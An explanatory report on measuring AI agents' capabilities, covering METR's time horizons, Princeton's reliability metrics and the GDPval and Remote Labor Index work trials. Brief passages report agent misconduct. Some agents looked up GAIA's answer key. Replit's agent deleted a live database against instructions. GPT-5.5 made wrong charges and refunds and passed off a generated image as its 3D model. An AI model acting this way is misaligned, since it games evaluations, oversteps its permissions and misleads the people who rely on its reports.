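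When METR published the method in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the old and new estimates in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set | 95% interval, enlarged set |
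|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the change in tasks and to chance. Its new harness had a smaller effect overall, but on the original tasks it cut GPT-4o's estimated horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR considers the enlarged task set better but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

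By spring 2026 the best models were passing most of these tasks too. METR stopped adding models to the chart in May and built a harder set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

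A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. In January, Kwa still stood by an extrapolation of the older trend in which models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would get there in less than ten months, in the second half of 2027. This assumes that the recent pace will hold. It also treats an hour on the new tasks as equal to an hour on the old ones, even though the January revision moved some estimates by more than half.

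METR also compared models directly with skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, and found that the models usually match or beat them. An optimisation task involves improving something as far as possible, such as the speed of a program, so it can show whose work is better as well as who finishes. These comparisons are stronger evidence of expert-level ability than a horizon, since a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in that time. But they don't show that models beat the best people in the field. Kwa wrote of the earlier tests that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people METR timed.

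### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also includes tasks relevant to AI research that a program cannot score. In one, models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers assess the designs. In another, models rate philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that models rated arguments worse than people did. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

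The result on philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. Researchers reject many of their colleagues' ideas too, so the score of zero for test design would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same judges found useful. Even so, the same generation of models that can finish half of a set of multi-day programming tasks could not produce one test that METR's staff considered useful.

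*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a similar weakness in how AI models choose research projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

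With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It is clearer that it did worse than people. But the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better, so an AI model with excellent but unusual judgment would score badly. The only way to rule this out is to carry out both projects in each pair, which is one reason judgment takes so much work to test.

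### The pull towards checkable work

Both the time horizon and recent training methods favour tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks many times and reward the successful attempts. This works best when a program can recognise success immediately, and much less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to become clear.

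Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as training material. Developers already train their models extensively on such tasks, so scores on a new one will tend to overstate how well the models do at real work. A tester can avoid this only by making gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use, and those companies have far more money. Kwa adds that testers mostly write tasks they expect models to master within a year or two, which may also bias the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point about selection and argues that horizons are much shorter in companies' data on their own staff's use of AI.

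Epoch AI found the same pattern when it checked several measures of progress for acceleration. The three that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking an answer is easy. Another, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models no access to external tools and developers have focused on training models that use them. Its data covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

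A doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore good evidence about software tasks with clear goals, but much weaker evidence about research or office work in general. For a similar reason, METR limited its finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic to well-specified tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

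### Whether a minute means the same everywhere

Even within software, the formula makes the strong assumption that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a single curve, fitted to all the models together, that could rise faster in some places than in others but never fall.

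The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took 3. If a model passes slightly less than half of the tasks in this range, a small improvement could lift it above half at nearly every length, raising its horizon from a few minutes to almost half an hour. On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases, but models needed far less improvement to make the first.

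A flexible curve can always fit its own data closely, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that were not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used.

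Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the criticism affects the middle of the historical record much more than recent estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may be a good record of progress in software ability, even where its units are misleading.

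### How far the estimates move

People work at very different speeds, so the human times are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. METR's formula treats both as exact.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

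An error that changes all task times by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth from one model to the next stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical professional, so recent horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

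Several other choices also move the estimates, and they do not all push in the same direction.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer | Up by 28–47% |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Limit every task's length to 8 hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
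| Use other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually by 5–10% either way for others |

The first row comes from ErnestScribbler and the others from Barry. METR ignores failed human attempts because, as Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. Noise inflates the best models' horizons because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated. The large effect of the public tasks on Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks, which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

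Barry also found that, oddly, a model's 50% horizon can rise because it carelessly fails a few very short tasks. The formula predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so these failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When he changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, the curve became steeper. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

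The 80% horizons are more disputed. Barry's alternative curves raise them by up to 100% for recent models, whereas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Nguyen and Fithian's main model also allows for this variation, but its curves for the strongest AI models are close to the simple ones, so a tenfold error looks unlikely for those models. Moss's correction would still move forecasts by at most about a year, because it shifts all the horizons together.

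With this much uncertainty, a claim that one model's horizon is 10% longer than another's is worthless. When Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa said the true figure might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The long-term growth estimate is far more reliable. Estimated horizons grew 450-fold, from 3.6 minutes for a version of GPT-4 to 27 hours for the best public model in November 2026. If the early figure were 2.3 times too low and the recent one 2.3 times too high, the increase would still be about 85-fold.

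### Other kinds of work

A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied the method beyond software, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its horizon on METR's software tasks at the time was around two hours.

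For some kinds of work, human time is not a useful measure of difficulty because it does not predict which tasks AI will fail. METR found that human time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon from such data, but a longer horizon would not show that a model had become able to do harder work.

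### Too few long tasks

METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. Adding such long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, even if every attempt succeeded.

When the available tasks are too short, a strong model's horizon depends more on the formula than on the data. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks that take 30 hours, the longest available. Its 50% horizon would be about 80 hours with a β of 0.6 and about 130 hours with a β of 0.4, though no one would have tested it on tasks near either length.

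The November set includes tasks with much longer estimated times, which raises this limit. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the straight line. If difficulty levels off again at some length, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement will produce a very large jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon will barely grow even when models make real progress.

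The meaning of a horizon also becomes less clear as it grows, because almost any project that takes a person months involves other people. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. The AI might match someone who works on a project for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or it might need no manager at all. METR's original tasks don't show which, because the model never exchanges messages with a person in any of them.

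## Repeated trials and the measurement of reliability

A time horizon, like most benchmark scores, comes from an average success rate, which leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of an airline's refund requests correctly. One fails on every request involving a group booking and succeeds on the rest, so the airline can send those requests to its staff. The other fails on a random fifth of requests, so a customer who is refused today might get the refund by asking again tomorrow. The airline would also want to know whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and how serious its typical failure is, since a misspelt name matters less than a cancelled flight.

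*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton University group, is the most detailed attempt to measure these differences. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The data support this for open-ended tasks, but on more structured tasks the size of the gap depends heavily on how one defines reliability.

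### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can kill people.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
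| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How well it holds up when the instructions are reworded |
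| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

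Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Repeating, rewording and breaking the tasks

The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine several facts into a short answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by chatting with a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

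The protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. The group set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests still made runs diverge. People often use higher temperatures, so their agents may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

To test prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". Each agent also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. GPT-4o then read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how seriously. The researchers acknowledge that a language model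 is not a fully reliable judge.

In the fault test, 20% of tool calls ran into a simulated problem such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the harness itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so a failure reaches the agent on roughly 2% of its calls. Most models scored close to 1 on this metric, but such a mild test is weak evidence that they would cope with badly broken tools.

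### Why one success in five scores the same as four

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run gives the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. The model's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Number of tasks | Consistency of each task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.36 |
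| 0 | 20 | 1 |

The agent succeeds on 300 of 500 runs, an accuracy of 60%, and its outcome consistency is (40 + 7.2 + 7.2 + 20) / 100, or about 0.74. An agent that always solved the same 60 tasks and always failed the other 40 would have the same accuracy and a consistency of 1. If it solved each task in three of its five runs, its accuracy would still be 60% but its consistency would be only 0.04.

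A task solved once in five runs gets the same consistency score as one solved four times, because the formula measures only how far the results are from an even split. When a model that always failed a task starts to solve it once in five runs, the task's consistency therefore falls from 1 to 0.36, although the model has become more useful. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, answered 12.9% of questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

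One reason to score steady failure this way is that the airline with the group-booking problem benefits from knowing exactly what its agent can't do. But a buyer who reads "consistency 0.84" as a sign of dependable work would be badly misled.

The first version of the study contained a mistake in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so the agent in the table would have scored 0.60 instead of 0.74. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency from 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their post about that version. Four outside readers then independently pointed out the error. With the corrected formula, scores averaged over both benchmarks run from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard. The correction explains only part of the difference, because the group also changed the set of models.

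### Rewording and confidence

Prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed.

The test also assumes that rewording a prompt doesn't change its meaning. One of the paper's examples, which uses a stronger setting than the main results, changes "3 checked bags" to "a few bags with me---three total", which could include hand luggage. An agent that then books fewer checked bags has arguably followed its instructions. Prompt robustness on the dashboard ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and changes like this one may explain some of the shortfall.

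To calculate calibration, the group sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and solves 45 of them, or 75%. It states 50% confidence on another 40 and solves 20 of them. The first bin is off by 15 percentage points and the second has no error, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

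Good calibration does not guarantee useful warnings. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5. Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, but their discrimination has mostly stagnated or got worse on GAIA. It has generally improved on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72.

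### Two years of gains

The final version of the study added four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. In late November the dashboard still had no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models released since the summer. The group also blocked several ways agents could get GAIA's answers. The answer key had been among the files agents could open, and some agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of it.

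Princeton's scores for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, two models released about 25 months apart, give a rough idea of the pace of progress. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 covers both benchmarks.

| Score | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 24 points |
| GAIA reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| τ-bench accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% | 28 points |
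| τ-bench reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

These gains are larger than a comparison of leading models would show, because Claude 3 Haiku was a cheap model even when it was new. Accuracy also had far more room to rise, since it started near the bottom of the scale while reliability started around 0.7. On τ-bench, accuracy rose 74% of the way from its starting point to a perfect score and reliability rose 63% of the way, so by this measure the two improved nearly equally. On GAIA, reliability lagged much more clearly, at 32% compared with 57% for accuracy. Princeton also reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

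Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in structured work. An airline agent has a short list of permitted actions, so a small difference between two runs often doesn't change the outcome. On the open web, the same difference can lead to a different search, source and answer. GPT-5.5's effort also varied a lot on GAIA. Its resource consistency of 0.61 means the cost, time and number of calls for a single question typically varied by about half their average.

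### How much of the gap comes from the metrics

One objection is that some of these metrics, especially the Brier score, still depend on accuracy. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with no self-knowledge that always stated 90% confidence would score 0.35 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench, 0.67 at GPT-5.2's and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's. The models actually scored 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84, which is hardly better.

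The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, but it accounted for nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.2 on τ-bench. An agent could therefore make most of that gain by solving more tasks, without getting better at judging its own work. GPT-5.5 did get better at this, since GPT-5.2's discrimination was only 0.57, but the overall score barely reflects it.

Outcome consistency can also be wrong in the other direction, hiding a real improvement. Although the paper describes five runs per task, the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three at each of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9, so the consistency score gives the number of such tasks. The same calculation works for Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline,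 clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages.

| Model | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 from the oldest model to the newest. A user might reasonably ask instead whether an agent that can do a task at all will do it every time. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 30% in all three runs, GPT-5.2 about 67% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. By that standard, reliability improved greatly, mostly alongside accuracy. Both measures are valid, but outcome consistency is designed to be independent of capability, so it counts reliable failure as much as reliable success, which few people choosing an agent want.

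Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the stronger objection that reliability is redundant, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They reply that current models are far from always right, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The trial of simulated business tasks by Li, Ko and colleagues supports their reply, since Claude Opus 5 was only moderately more accurate than Kimi K3 but far more likely to solve a task in all 20 runs.

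### A narrow base and no human comparison

The τ-bench results cover only 26 airline tasks, and the outcome consistency of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differs by a single task, so the data can't show which is more consistent. GAIA is larger, but the group tested each benchmark with only one harness, and a different harness might produce different results. Li and colleagues' trial has many more tasks and runs, but it doesn't measure robustness to rewording or how well models judge their own work.

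The study also doesn't show that its scores predict trouble in real use. Rabanser and colleagues match their metrics to three known incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that testing with their metrics could have revealed each weakness in advance. That is plausible, but they drew the connection after the incidents and did not test the systems involved. Scoring agents before release and then counting incidents would provide better evidence.

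Most of the metrics have no human baseline either. People answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but that does not show whether the same person would give the same answer twice. An employee might approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Friday, and few employers would find out. Repeating a task with people is difficult because they remember it, whereas an agent can start afresh each time. Researchers could give the same staff closely matched requests some weeks apart and record how often their answers differed and how confident they were. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether an outcome consistency of 0.83 is better or worse than that of ordinary office staff.

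Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, so they suggest leaving out the consistency metric for such work.

### From one failure in a billion to one in fifty

Other industries set explicit limits on failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels of strictness. Rabanser and colleagues cite a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000 for the highest level, although the standard's upper limit is one in 10,000 for equipment that acts only on demand.

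Nobody can establish the aviation figure by repeated trials alone, because by the rule of three it would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead analyse components and how they are known to fail, and add backups that fail independently. Two independent components that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A second language model is a much weaker backup, because models often share training data and make the same mistakes. Engineers also know roughly what conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas an agent may receive almost any request.

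In their post, Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. An airline's agent handling 1,000 requests a day would make one mistake a day at 99.9%, one every hundred days at 99.999%, and about 205 a day at GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench. The benchmark is also far too small to test for these standards. Even 78 successes in 78 attempts would rule out only failure rates above about 4%, and demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take around 300,000 trials without a failure.

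The same post estimates that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the linear trend continued, but it doesn't expect that to happen. It expects each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. The post has no data on agents already above 99% to support this expectation.

Whether an agent's record is acceptable depends on how much harm its failures do, as well as on its accuracy. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench conversations, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score is still 0.96, because the formula multiplies the two figures and subtracts the result from 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Such a record might be tolerable if a supervisor approved every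 payment, but not if the agent sent money by itself.

Most office tasks need much less reliability than aviation because their errors do little harm and can be reversed. If an agent sorts 1,000 emails and misfiles 2% of them, correcting the errors at a minute each takes 20 minutes. If another agent pays 1,000 invoices and sends a single payment of $10,000 to the wrong account, its failure rate is a twentieth as high, but the company may lose the whole sum. Many tools also produce drafts that a person reads before anyone acts on them, so a bad draft wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

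This reasoning assumes that someone notices the errors. Checking all 1,000 emails could take longer than sorting them by hand. If the agent's confidence predicted its errors well, a person could find most of the mistakes by checking only the 100 emails with the lowest confidence scores. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that selecting by confidence was little better than choosing at random for most models. It was modestly useful only with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

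## Trials of paid work and everyday business

An employer considering an AI agent wants to know how consistently it behaves and whether its work is worth paying for. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving AI systems tasks that professionals are paid to do, putting a model in charge of a small shop, and timing programmers with and without AI.

Success in one of these trials does not imply success in the others. Lawyers might prefer an AI's draft contracts to a colleague's in a blind comparison, but the AI could not replace the colleague if it couldn't find out what the client wanted. It might also save lawyers no time, if checking its drafts took as long as writing their own. An AI whose drafts usually lost the comparison might still speed up a lawyer who kept the good parts.

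### Blind comparisons across 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of office work named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the roughly five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

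Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished product, and usually some reference files. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five per occupation.

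To grade a task, an expert in the same occupation compares unlabeled work from a human and an AI and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three experts judge each result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's report for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

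Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's. An equally good model with the same share of ties would have won 43%, for a score of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore probably somewhat further behind the professionals than its score of 47.6% suggests.

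The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on how much the experts cared about appearance. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether the experts judged as a paying customer would. For example, a customer might reject a good-looking spreadsheet after finding a wrong total.

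More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that told the model to check its files as images and gave other advice on quality removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI system can deliver a whole freelance project that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from past jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of old work. After adding some projects from other sources and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work they delivered. They keep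 230 of the projects private to limit contamination.

The original work took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, although half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs involving dealing with people, and products that an evaluator could not easily examine in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a website. Most of the remaining projects produce something to look at or listen to.

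Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but nearly everything failed, so they would have agreed often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

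In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives rates of 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

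Some of this rise came from changes in the test setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. But the setup can't explain the whole rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 when both had the critic. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more per word.

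At the full budget of $150 per attempt and a 15.8% pass rate, each accepted project would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost of the attempts was lower because many did not use their whole budget, but this estimate leaves out the cost of paying someone to find the one good project in every six.

AI judges can't yet replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on older AI models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce the attractive picture that was supposed to show it. An evaluator can catch this only by opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the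 right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

### Why the two scores were so far apart

In 2025, one benchmark seemed to show AI nearly matching professionals, while another seemed to show it failing at almost all of the work they do.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Projects that freelancers had already completed |
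| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and graphic design |
| A pass | An expert likes it at least as much as the human's | A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the human's |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both benchmarks supply everything a worker would need for the task, so missing information does not explain the difference. The grading rules probably explain only a little of it. RLI's rule is stricter on work with a hidden fault that makes it unusable, while GDPval's can be stricter on work that is good enough but slightly worse than the human's, because an expert who sees any difference can prefer the human version.

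The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often on RLI's longer projects and, if anything, did slightly better on them. This is evidence against project length, a more obvious explanation that Brand and Burnham consider part of the answer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a recorded tune, but took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Results on a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, also count against length. Its tasks, in banking, consulting and law, take people only two hours on average, but the best score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's. Its makers had deliberately made the tasks hard for AI and added irrelevant files.

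The type of product is the most convincing explanation. Language models had much more practice with text and spreadsheets than with 3D design programs, and were worse at judging what they saw on a screen than at judging text. The early RLI setup added to the problem. Popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the operating system the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives.

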